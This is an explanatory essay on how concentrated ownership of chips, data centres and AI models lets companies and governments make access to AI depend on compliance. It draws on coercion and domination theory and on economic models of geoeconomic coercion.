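# Concentrated control of AI infrastructure and access that depends on compliance

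## What it means for access to AI to depend on compliance

Most people who use advanced artificial intelligence reach it over the internet and do not have their own copy. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and users send it requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. The provider that runs the model can refuse a request. A cloud company that rents chips to the provider can also stop the service, as can a government with legal authority over either of them. Each is a gatekeeper, meaning a company or government that can grant or withhold access to something others need.

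Access is conditional when the gatekeeper grants, keeps or restores it only if the user meets a requirement. Put so broadly, the idea accuses nobody of anything, since a bookshop also makes access to its books conditional. Everything depends on the particulars, and four questions bring them out:

1. Who controls access?
2. Who must comply?
3. What does the gatekeeper demand?
4. What does the gatekeeper withhold from those who refuse?

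A provider may cut off an entire firm because of one employee's conduct, so most of the people who lose access were not the one who had to comply. A gatekeeper may also withhold much less than the whole service, such as only the newest model or a few weeks of early access.

The executive order on AI that President Trump issued in June 2026 invites developers to give the US government their most capable models 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", who get early access. The government's 30 days are reportedly meant to let officials find and fix vulnerabilities first. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) shows how much the order leaves unclear. Developers and the government together control access, and any organisation that wants a model early must satisfy them. But the order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long the partners' early access lasts,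 so outsiders cannot tell what they must do to qualify or how much they lose if rejected. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, which can also require access to models but does so under a published statute. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, such as vetting experts before they receive a model without its usual safeguards. It objects that nobody has settled who sets the tiers, what published criteria they must use, or what recourse people have if they are denied access.

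### A price, a use rule and an unrelated demand

Conditions on access come in three kinds: prices, use rules and unrelated demands. A provider sets a price if, for example, it charges a translator 30 dollars a month and suspends the account when the payments stop. It enforces a use rule if it forbids customers to write malicious software with its model and bans a man who does. It makes an unrelated demand if it closes the account of a baker who has only used the model for bookkeeping, because she criticised the government online, and tells her she may come back when she deletes the post.

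Unrelated demands are the central worry about conditional access for two reasons. First, they can cover anything a person does, whereas a price applies only to the sale and a use rule only to how the product is used. The baker's post, for example, uses none of the provider's computing and doesn't involve its model. Second, the provider gains leverage over her opinions as the model gets better at bookkeeping, because the more she relies on it, the more she will give up to keep it.

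*Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports one account of what is wrong with threats to do something permissible. Some theorists hold that a proposal is illegitimate if the threatened act, though permissible by itself, has no proper connection with what the speaker wants. An example is threatening to report a man's crimes unless he enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes and recruiting for trials are both permissible, but on this view it is wrong to make one depend on the other. By the same reasoning, the provider may have every right to choose its customers and still do wrong by making the baker's access depend on the baker's politics.

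But improper connection is hard to define, and governments often tie unlike things together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion mentions highway money that depends on states passing particular laws. Just Security likens the AI order to the Compact for Higher Education, under which the Trump administration offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they took on obligations across a wide range of issues.

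A use rule can also become an unrelated demand without any change to its wording, if that wording is vague. A ban on writing malicious software covers a specific act, but a ban on "endangering public order" lets the provider decide what counts, and it may then treat a union's strike leaflet as harmful use. If the baker drafts her post with the model, she is in the same trouble as before, although the provider can truthfully say that it restricts only how people use its product. If the rule bans "dangerous users" instead of dangerous uses, the provider can even use what she writes elsewhere as evidence against her.

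All of this can happen without bad faith. RUSI describes a process that scholars call securitisation, in which people recast an issue as a threat urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. The officials involved may sincerely believe that each wider reading of "harmful" protects the public. Providers also have a decent reason for loose wording, because people given a list of forbidden acts may look for one it omits. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, so it matters a good deal who interprets the rule and whether a user can appeal.

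### Threats and offers

A gatekeeper who tells someone to comply or lose access may be making a threat, or only an offer that the person may decline. Modern discussion of this question starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q not to do something when P aims to stop Q from doing it, P credibly tells Q that P will impose some unwelcome consequence if Q does it, and Q holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

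Threats and offers have the same logical form. A robber and a travel agent can both say, "I will do C if and only if you do A." The difference depends on the baseline, meaning what the other person could otherwise expect to happen. A woman who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so a robber who will hurt her if she keeps it is making a threat, because he proposes to leave her worse off than the baseline. The travel agent is only making an offer, because a woman who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

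But "expect" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to spare him tomorrow if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick called it a threat because the slave himself would prefer the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for 20 dollars demands some disagreeable task as well. Nozick suggests that the new demand is a threat compared with what usually happens, even though morally the supplier ought to sell nothing.

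Like the addict, the baker had been paying and could expect the service to continue, so the provider's demand, added to the usual terms, is a threat. If the provider asks for the same political silence from a florist who is opening his first account, refusing leaves him where he was before. Compared with the usual course of events, this is an offer, and it becomes a threat only if providers owe people access to AI whatever their politics, which is a contested moral claim. Worse, once the provider has written the condition into every new contract, silence becomes part of the normal terms, and customers can no longer show that the demand is a threat by pointing to those terms, as the baker could.

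Harry Frankfurt thought this sort of baseline too unstable to use. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, illustrates the objection with a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. That seems right about prices, but it raises a problem for the baker's case, because a demand for silence could also be described as a higher price. Anyone who looks only at how the terms have changed since last month has no good way to distinguish the two. Theorists who object to improper connections can distinguish them, because even a higher price concerns the sale, while the baker's post is unrelated to it.

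David Zimmerman looked instead at the alternatives. Suppose an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance, which is still better than starving. If the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman says, the offer is coercive, because it should be compared with how the islander would fare without that interference. For Joan McGregor, coercion in a market is the exercise of superior bargaining power over someone who depends on the stronger party and stands to suffer a significant evil, regardless of how that person came to be in the weaker position. Both views require knowing the outside option of an AI provider's users, which is the best they can do after refusing the provider's demand and losing access. Zimmerman's view also requires knowing whether the provider helped to make that option poor.

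### A provider that has never cut anyone off

If a provider has never closed an account or hinted that it might, it coerces nobody by Nozick's test, because it has made no threat and no one has given anything up in response to one. But a company that has built its whole business on the provider's model might still hesitate to testify against the provider in court.

Philip Pettit's theory of domination tries to explain what is wrong with access that depends on compliance. Pettit writes in the republican tradition, whose standard example of unfreedom is the slave of a kindly master who never interferes but could at any moment. Pettit (1996) says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies this definition to advertising and social media algorithms, and the definition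 fits a model provider at least as well.

A provider with a spotless record can still interfere with its customers' access. Whether it can do so at will and with impunity depends on outside constraints, such as a notice period that a court would enforce or a rival its customers could move to, and not on its good intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans like Frank Lovett deny that the powerful can even reduce domination by regulating themselves. If they are right, a provider's published promise to treat users fairly changes little until someone else can enforce it.

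Critics think that treating the mere power to interfere as domination makes domination far too common. A strong man could overpower most of the people he meets, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Marilyn Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted interference should count, which would mean that an AI provider that has never interfered or tried to does not dominate its users. One republican reply is that domination requires power a person can use without risk of sanction, and the law already restrains the strong man and the nurse. Another is that, under Friedman's proposal, a violent husband would not dominate a wife who avoids his temper only by constantly flattering him.

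The republican view seems more convincing for AI, but it needs a threshold, or every website that can block a visitor would count as a minor form of domination. Marciniak (2026) offers a usable one in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Marciniak does not treat concentration as a violation of rights in itself, but considers the risk greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected have no effective review. An image generator that bans people arbitrarily may well be opaque, but hardly anyone needs it. A model that a tax office runs on could meet all four conditions even if its owner has never refused anyone access. The owner's restraint so far is poor evidence of how the next owner would act, or a government that can give the owner orders.

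### Seeing what passes and denying passage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how such power can extend over thousands of parties at once. They studied the networks that carry money and information between countries, in which a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else. These hubs formed because users join networks that others have already joined and because central operators have lower costs, not because anyone built them as tools of statecraft. Once the hubs have formed, it is hard for users to leave unless everyone leaves together.

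A state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a central observer could watch everybody. The state can also deny or penalise passage, which they call the chokepoint effect. States have used SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, in both ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Lawfare recounts, the United States used intelligence from SWIFT to target organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

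A state with authority over the hub also needs laws and agencies to exercise that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could require internet companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for requiring them to cut other states out of the network. Farrell and Newman oppose the more hopeful view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several hubs to coexist and the imbalances between them to shrink over time.

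An AI provider can normally read and sort the requests that reach its computers, whether they contain a schoolchild's question or a company's source code, and it can refuse them there. Reading requests helps it enforce its conditions, since a demand is of little use to a gatekeeper that cannot tell who has met it. Farrell and Newman wrote about states. Unlike a state, a company needs no statute to close an account, but it may have competitors, and it is subject to governments, which can use its position for their own ends. After a US order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described access to such models as a chokepoint under American control and compared it with Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

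### The place of the subject among catastrophic risks

Closing one person's account does little harm, but people who study catastrophic risks from AI count concentrated control over it among them, alongside engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. They worry about what could follow if whole populations came to depend on AI for their livelihoods and for the running of the state. John Locke thought a person was worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand than under that of a hundred thousand separate men. Whoever controls access to AI might command far more than that, and might not need the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has sometimes stopped a ruler. The extreme case, in which a very small group holds power that nobody else can contest or take back, is called extreme power concentration. The argument for taking it seriously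 assumes, among other things, that people will depend heavily on AI and that those who lose access will have no alternative. Either assumption could prove false.

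## Who owns the chips, data centres and models

Someone who loses access to one AI service can switch only if another company offers an alternative, and that company also depends on suppliers. A chatbot and its model rely on one company that designed the chips, another that manufactured them, and another that built the machines in the factory. If a company at any of these layers refuses to supply its customers, the refusal can eventually affect the chatbot's users. Competition within a layer reduces this risk, because a customer refused by one company may be able to buy from another.

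The layers also differ in how quickly a refusal to supply takes effect. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, but chips already in a data centre keep working after their manufacturer stops selling.

### Machines, factories and chip designs

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and they print the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines in the world, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. If ASML refused to supply a chipmaker, the chipmaker's existing machines would keep running. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But the chipmaker would struggle to expand its production of the most advanced chips. Older deep ultraviolet machines can do some of the same work by exposing a layer several times, which adds steps and cost.

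Chinese chipmakers are roughly in this position because of export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods or technology to foreign countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, they still bought a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025, for factories that make less advanced chips.

Most companies that design AI chips pay another company to make them, usually Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC's share is only 38% under a broader definition of the market, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025*, that includes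 companies making chips of their own design and firms that assemble chips.

TSMC's lead in AI chips, which neither figure measures, is probably larger than 72.5% suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found no other contract manufacturer with competitive volume in the processes used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Intel and Samsung both released chips made with 2-nanometre processes in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But releasing a first chip is much easier than producing in large volumes, and TSMC's advanced lines were full that spring. A chip designer that TSMC turned away would have had trouble placing most of its orders elsewhere.

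The American company Nvidia designed the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch does not give an exact share, but Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide about a fifth of the total, so Nvidia's share is at most about four-fifths. AMD, Amazon and Huawei designed most of the rest.

China's experience suggests what can happen when a government cuts buyers off from the leading chips. After the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Some Chinese companies legally rented American chips in data centres abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers also brought in the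 computing power of 300,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 and 2025. China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 equal only about 400,000 H100s.

Even with all these substitutes, China remained far behind. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before, and even the highest estimate of smuggling would raise that only to about 13%. A buyer that cannot get new chips quickly loses share, even if its existing chips keep working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a company that bought nothing that year ended it with a third of its former share.

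### Data centres and the cloud

Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre and cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. All except Meta run large businesses that rent computing power to others.

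Companies don't publish full counts of their chips, so Epoch infers who owns them. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each chip can perform at peak. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

Epoch credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they designed for themselves, at least up to the end of 2025. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers, the hyperscalers, bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's reported capital spending. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1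 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than average. A hyperscaler that provides 20% of Nvidia's revenue therefore gets about 21% of the chips.

The result is an informed but fairly loose estimate. Peak speed ignores differences in memory and software, and some of the chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's own newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In both estimates, the hyperscalers are well ahead and gaining slowly.

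Shipment figures are available for 2026, but ownership figures are not yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that TPU shipments reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, about half the total TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Google will not own all of these TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Epoch expected Anthropic's share to be 10% to 20% of the year's production if forecasts held.

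Cloud computing as a whole is also concentrated, though most of it has nothing to do with AI models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) says three companies control roughly two-thirds of it and warns that whoever controls access to computing power can decide whose models compete and which start-ups grow.

A developer whose cloud provider cuts it off cannot train its models or serve its users until it finds other chips. A start-up that rents eight chips could probably replace them quickly, but a large developer would need hundreds of thousands. Supply was so tight in the first months of 2026 that rental prices rose by about 30%.

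### Models and applications

Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others develop them, and most keep their models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer or its partners. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. These figures combine many competing companies, so they measure how much of the market depends on companies' continued permission, not how much any one developer controls.

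When a developer withdraws a model, the applications built on it stop working until their makers adapt them to another. Even small changes can be expensive. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the way outside software connected to its GPT-3.5 model. Their makers could have moved to a competitor or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can run on anyone's hardware without the developer's continuing permission. However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

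Applications are the layer that most people see. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This figure can't be read as a market share, because many of those people also use AI inside Google's search engine or on Meta's social networks. Someone who loses an account with one application can usually open one with another, so exclusion at this layer alone does little harm unless the account holds years of work. Exclusion is worse if the company also controls the layers below. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, develops models and runs applications, and it rents computing to several of its competitors.

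### Owning compute, using it and having authority over it

Several parties share control of a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Oracle is reportedly buying all of the chips, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. OpenAI uses the computing power but, as far as Epoch knows, owns none of the data centre. The US government owns none of it either, but has legal authority over everyone involved. Oracle could stop the service, OpenAI decides who may use the models that run there, and the government may be able to give orders to both.

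OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the companies with some of the most advanced models depend on landlords. Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 cover five leading developers:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
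| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that around 16 million were running at the time, so these developers used perhaps 38% of the world's AI compute. The rest ran software such as smaller developers' models, biology and robotics programs, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

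OpenAI and Anthropic could come to use most of the world's AI compute while possibly still owning little of it. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five.

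A government may have legal authority over AI infrastructure because a company has its headquarters in the country, because the data centre is there, or because the technology came from there. This authority is separate from ownership and use. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so the same chips can be subject to the laws of two countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now makes advanced chips in Arizona, where it must obey American law.

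Many governments want to depend less on other countries for computing. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" loosely for projects that build computing capacity outside the United States, usually privately owned with government support. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. A French company that owns chips in France no longer has to worry that an American cloud company will switch them off, but it still has to buy the next generation from Nvidia, under whatever export controls the United States has by then. Huawei is a possible alternative, but its chips are slower and less cost-efficient, and the United States has warned that anyone who uses its Ascend chips may face "substantial criminal and administrative penalties".

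### Many sellers and one government

Google holds a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. The US government has authority over the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, which are all American and together hold more than three-quarters.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five American cloud companies has a 1 in 5 chance of refusing a certain customer, and that each decides independently. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and a sixth company would cut it to about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 50 chance that the US government orders all of them to refuse. The customer's risk of losing all access is then at least 1 in 50 however many American companies enter the market, and only a seller outside the government's reach could bring it below that.

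A government with authority over a company still needs the kinds of laws and agencies that Farrell and Newman describe to make the company do a particular thing. The United States has them for controlling exports, but it would find it much harder to lawfully make every cloud company drop an American customer because of the customer's politics.

A more hopeful view is that competition keeps each of these companies in check, and there is good evidence that customers and suppliers use it that way. OpenAI began with Microsoft and has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to take over an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few big buyers don't dominate its market, while Google and Amazon design their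 own chips to depend less on Nvidia. A cloud company that made improper demands of such a valuable customer would risk losing it to a competitor.

This protects customers against the companies themselves, though less so when spare chips are scarce or when a customer is small and has less to offer a rival. It offers much less protection against a government that can command all the companies at once.

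The United States doesn't control every layer, since its cloud companies need chips from Taiwan, and Taiwan's factories need Dutch machines. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could press Washington by holding back supplies. But if American companies had dropped a customer on Washington's orders, this would help that customer only if Washington gave way. In the meantime, everyone else would have fewer new chips.

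## How the threat of losing access produces compliance

A gatekeeper usually loses money when it cuts off a paying customer. It gains when the customer gives in to avoid losing access, so its power depends on how much customers will give up to keep that access. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this for trade between countries. The gatekeeper there is a powerful country, such as the United States, which can shut foreign banks out of much of the world's financial system, or China, which can withhold manufactured goods. It has no legal authority over the foreign firms it wants to influence, so it threatens to stop supplying them.

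### The gap between complying and refusing

The theory has three stages. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms, knowing that threats may follow. The gatekeeper then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm must do something it would otherwise avoid, such as making a payment or buying less from a rival, or lose the gatekeeper's supplies. Finally, the firms produce with whatever supplies they still have.

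Suppose a firm would earn 100 a year with access and 60 without it. It will accept any demand that costs it up to 40. In symbols, if V is what the firm earns with access, C is the cost of the demand and O is the firm's outside option, it complies when

V − C ≥ O

The most the gatekeeper can extract is therefore V − O, and Clayton and colleagues use this gap to measure its power. If a firm could earn 98 with a competitor's product, the gatekeeper has little power over it, even if the firm uses the gatekeeper's product all day.

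People may have to give up something other than money to keep their access. For example, a baker whose provider objects to her politics will delete a political post if she values it less than her account.

Threats to cut off access seem to work less well when the target has alternatives, much as the theory predicts. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) notes that sanctions on Russia's oil and gas exports were less effective because China and India were large buyers. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain had no alternative to American support for its currency reserves. When the United States threatened to withhold that support during an attack on the pound, Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

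A gatekeeper can widen the gap between having access and losing it in two ways. It can make access more valuable by improving its product or selling it cheaply, which customers will welcome. It can also make refusal more painful by requiring customers to use the local alternative less. The second method works especially well for payment systems, which become more useful as more banks join. Each bank that leaves the local system makes it a slightly worse fallback for the banks that remain.

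Low prices can therefore increase a seller's power. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China may gain by subsidising exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from making the same goods. An AI provider that sells below cost could be doing something similar or just competing for customers, and its prices alone don't show which.

### How the loss grows with the gatekeeper's share

To estimate the gap, Clayton and colleagues assume that a country imports inputs from several suppliers that are imperfect substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the quantity buyers buy from it falls by about σ% relative to the quantity they buy from the other.

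If the gatekeeper supplies a share ω of the basket and withdraws, the cost of the basket is multiplied by

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

The basket becomes more expensive in this calculation because buyers are left with a poorer mix and need more of it to get the same result, even though the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices.

For finance, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78, a weighted average of earlier estimates for financial services (1.6) and insurance (2.2). For everything else they use 6. If a gatekeeper withdraws 71% of a country's imported financial services, 1/(1 − 0.71) is about 3.45, and raising that to the power 1/0.78 gives about 4.9. The country's imported financial services would cost almost five times as much. Other shares give these multiples of the original cost:

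| Share withdrawn (ω) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) | Easy to replace (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 47 | 1.8 |

When suppliers are hard to replace, the last few percentage points of market share matter most. An increase in share from 85% to 95% quadruples the cost of a withdrawal, while a fall from 90% to 80% cuts the cost multiple from about 19 to 8. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. Clayton and colleagues conclude that if China took even a tenth of that market, the US-led group would lose a great deal of power and China would not gain as much. This is the main economic case for policies to diversify supply.

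The shares 0.25 and 0.71 are roughly Google's and the five hyperscalers' shares of the world's AI compute, but applying the formula to AI is only an illustration. Nobody has established a value of σ for AI. The closest evidence concerns how buyers respond to prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access AI models from many companies. When a company changed its price for running a given model, use of that model through that company moved in the opposite direction by a slightly larger percentage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's own traffic, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. These figures measure different things, and neither is σ. They also come from ordinary price differences, which may be a poor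 guide to what buyers would do if a supplier disappeared.

The formula requires a company's share of a particular user's spending, which is different from its share of the world's chips. The 0.71 figure would apply only if all five hyperscalers refused together or under a single government order.

The formula can also overstate the cost of losing a supplier when ω is calculated from an individual firm's own spending. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms they studied used just one AI model in any given month. If such a firm's supplier withdraws, ω is 1 and the formula gives an infinite cost, even though the firm might be able to open an account with a competitor the same day. Clayton and colleagues designed the formula for whole countries' purchases and assume that ω is always below 1.

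The formula covers only the imported basket, so even a large multiple may correspond to a small loss. The full measure of power also includes how much of its budget a country spends on the service and how much it buys at home. Suppose its firms spend 5% of their input budgets on AI, all of it foreign, and the gatekeeper controls 71% of that. With σ at 1.78 and the paper's other standard values, cutting them off would reduce their profits by about 27%. The loss would be about 15% if they bought half their AI from domestic suppliers, or about 5% if they bought it all from foreign suppliers but σ were 6. The firms would accept costs up to the size of these losses to keep access, so the result depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value.

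Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that elasticities are hard to estimate. Their main results use 2019 trade data and count only direct purchases, which leaves out, for instance, the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States. They also assume that the target is too small to affect world prices and that only one country makes threats, and they leave rivalry between several powerful countries to future research. The assumption that only one country makes threats fits AI badly, since a firm that refuses an American demand may be able to turn to a Chinese supplier.

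### Why a gatekeeper may bind itself

A gatekeeper that always takes the whole difference between what a firm earns with access and without it gives other countries no reason to depend on it. The firm in the first example earns 100 with access, pays 40 and keeps 60, the same as if it had refused. Its purchases from the gatekeeper also weaken the local alternative, which reduces what the firm could earn by refusing. In the simplest version of the theory, every other government responds by banning the gatekeeper's service. The gatekeeper then collects nothing, and the world loses an efficient shared system. Clayton and colleagues call this an extreme result, and their more general version predicts only a tendency in that direction.

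The gatekeeper can do better by promising in advance to take no more than a small fraction of what its customers earn with access. If it takes 10% from the firm in the example, it collects 10 instead of nothing, and the firm keeps 90. Clayton and colleagues see international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. A powerful country may gain from rules even if they restrain only itself, because the rules persuade others to keep using its system.

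A provider has the most to gain from breaking its promise once the promise has led customers to depend on it, because they then have the most to lose from being cut off. Customers who foresee this won't rely on the promise alone, so the provider has a commercial reason to accept the enforceable constraints that republican political theorists like Lovett want. Clayton and colleagues suggest that economic threats have increased in recent years partly because the American and Chinese governments became less committed to the earlier rules.

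A gatekeeper that promises restraint may make its customers more dependent, because people who expect fair treatment have less reason to maintain an alternative. If a later owner or government breaks the promise, those customers will be less able to refuse its demands than customers who never trusted their gatekeeper.

### Pressing firms or their government

If the United States wants to stop ASML from selling certain machines to China, it can press the company itself or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask which works better in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*. Their main example is a small European country whose firms use Huawei equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it.

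The United States gains an advantage by pressing firms separately. Suppose Huawei's equipment earns a group of firms 30 in total when they all use it, but would earn them only 8 if each had to use it alone. American supplies earn them 10. The United States tells each firm to drop Huawei or lose those supplies. A firm that expects the others to give in will give in too, because its share of the 10 is larger than its share of the 8. When every firm reasons this way, they give up 30 in total to keep 10.

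Their government knows that if it refuses on everyone's behalf, the firms will keep the full 30. If the rest of the economy earns 15 from American supplies, refusing would cost the country 25 in all. That is less than it would lose by giving up Huawei, so the government will not agree to abandon the equipment completely.

Threatening the government works better than threatening firms when a firm can do well with Huawei on its own. If the equipment would still earn the firms 20 without one another's support, a threat to withhold American supplies worth 10 won't make them give it up completely. The rest of the economy, however, might earn 40 from American supplies without using Huawei. The United States has plenty of power over those other firms but can demand only money from them. By threatening the government with the loss of all American supplies, worth 50, it can make the government end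 the use of Huawei, which is worth 30. The United States collects less money this way, so the method suits a gatekeeper that cares a great deal about stopping the activity.

The same reasoning may apply to AI. Suppose a gatekeeper wanted companies to abandon a competing AI model. If the software built around that model improved as more companies used it, the gatekeeper would have an advantage approaching them one by one. If the gatekeeper mostly supplied hospitals and banks but wanted to change what a few software companies do, it would do better to approach their government.

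Clayton and colleagues make strong assumptions to obtain these results. They assume that the target government does nothing to protect its firms when the gatekeeper presses them, but can make them do whatever it likes when the gatekeeper presses the government instead. They also assume that the gatekeeper can press only one or the other, whereas powerful countries usually press both. The argument could, they suggest, extend to groups of countries, with each European state taking the place of a firm and the European Union taking the place of their government.

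### Whether the gatekeeper would carry out the threat

A firm that thinks there is only a 50% chance of losing access will give up less to prevent it. If it weighs the loss by its probability, it will give up as much as 20 to meet demands when losing access would leave it 40 worse off. A cautious firm might give up more.

Clayton and colleagues mostly set aside what a gatekeeper loses by carrying out its threat. In their theory, each firm is so small that the gatekeeper loses nothing by cutting it off. That is close to true for a provider and a subscriber who pays 30 dollars a month. It is much less true for a cloud company and a developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips, at least when no other tenant is waiting for the chips. Threats against small users are therefore more believable, and small users also have the least to bargain with.

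When two countries stop trading, one usually loses much more than the other. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a halt in trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs among 80 economies. In the typical pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if they stopped trading with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less in either case. A threat is easier to believe when carrying it out would hurt the threatening country so little, but these losses are simulated and do not show that a government would be willing to act.

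A gatekeeper that cuts off a customer loses the sale, and other customers who see this may start looking for alternatives. Frequent cutoffs therefore give customers a reason to leave, but they may stop believing the threat if the gatekeeper never carries it out.

### The cost of changing AI supplier

Switching costs reduce the value of even a good alternative. Suppose a firm earns 100 with its current AI provider and would earn 90 with a competitor, but switching would cost 15. Its outside option in the first year is then 75, so the provider's power is 25 instead of 10.

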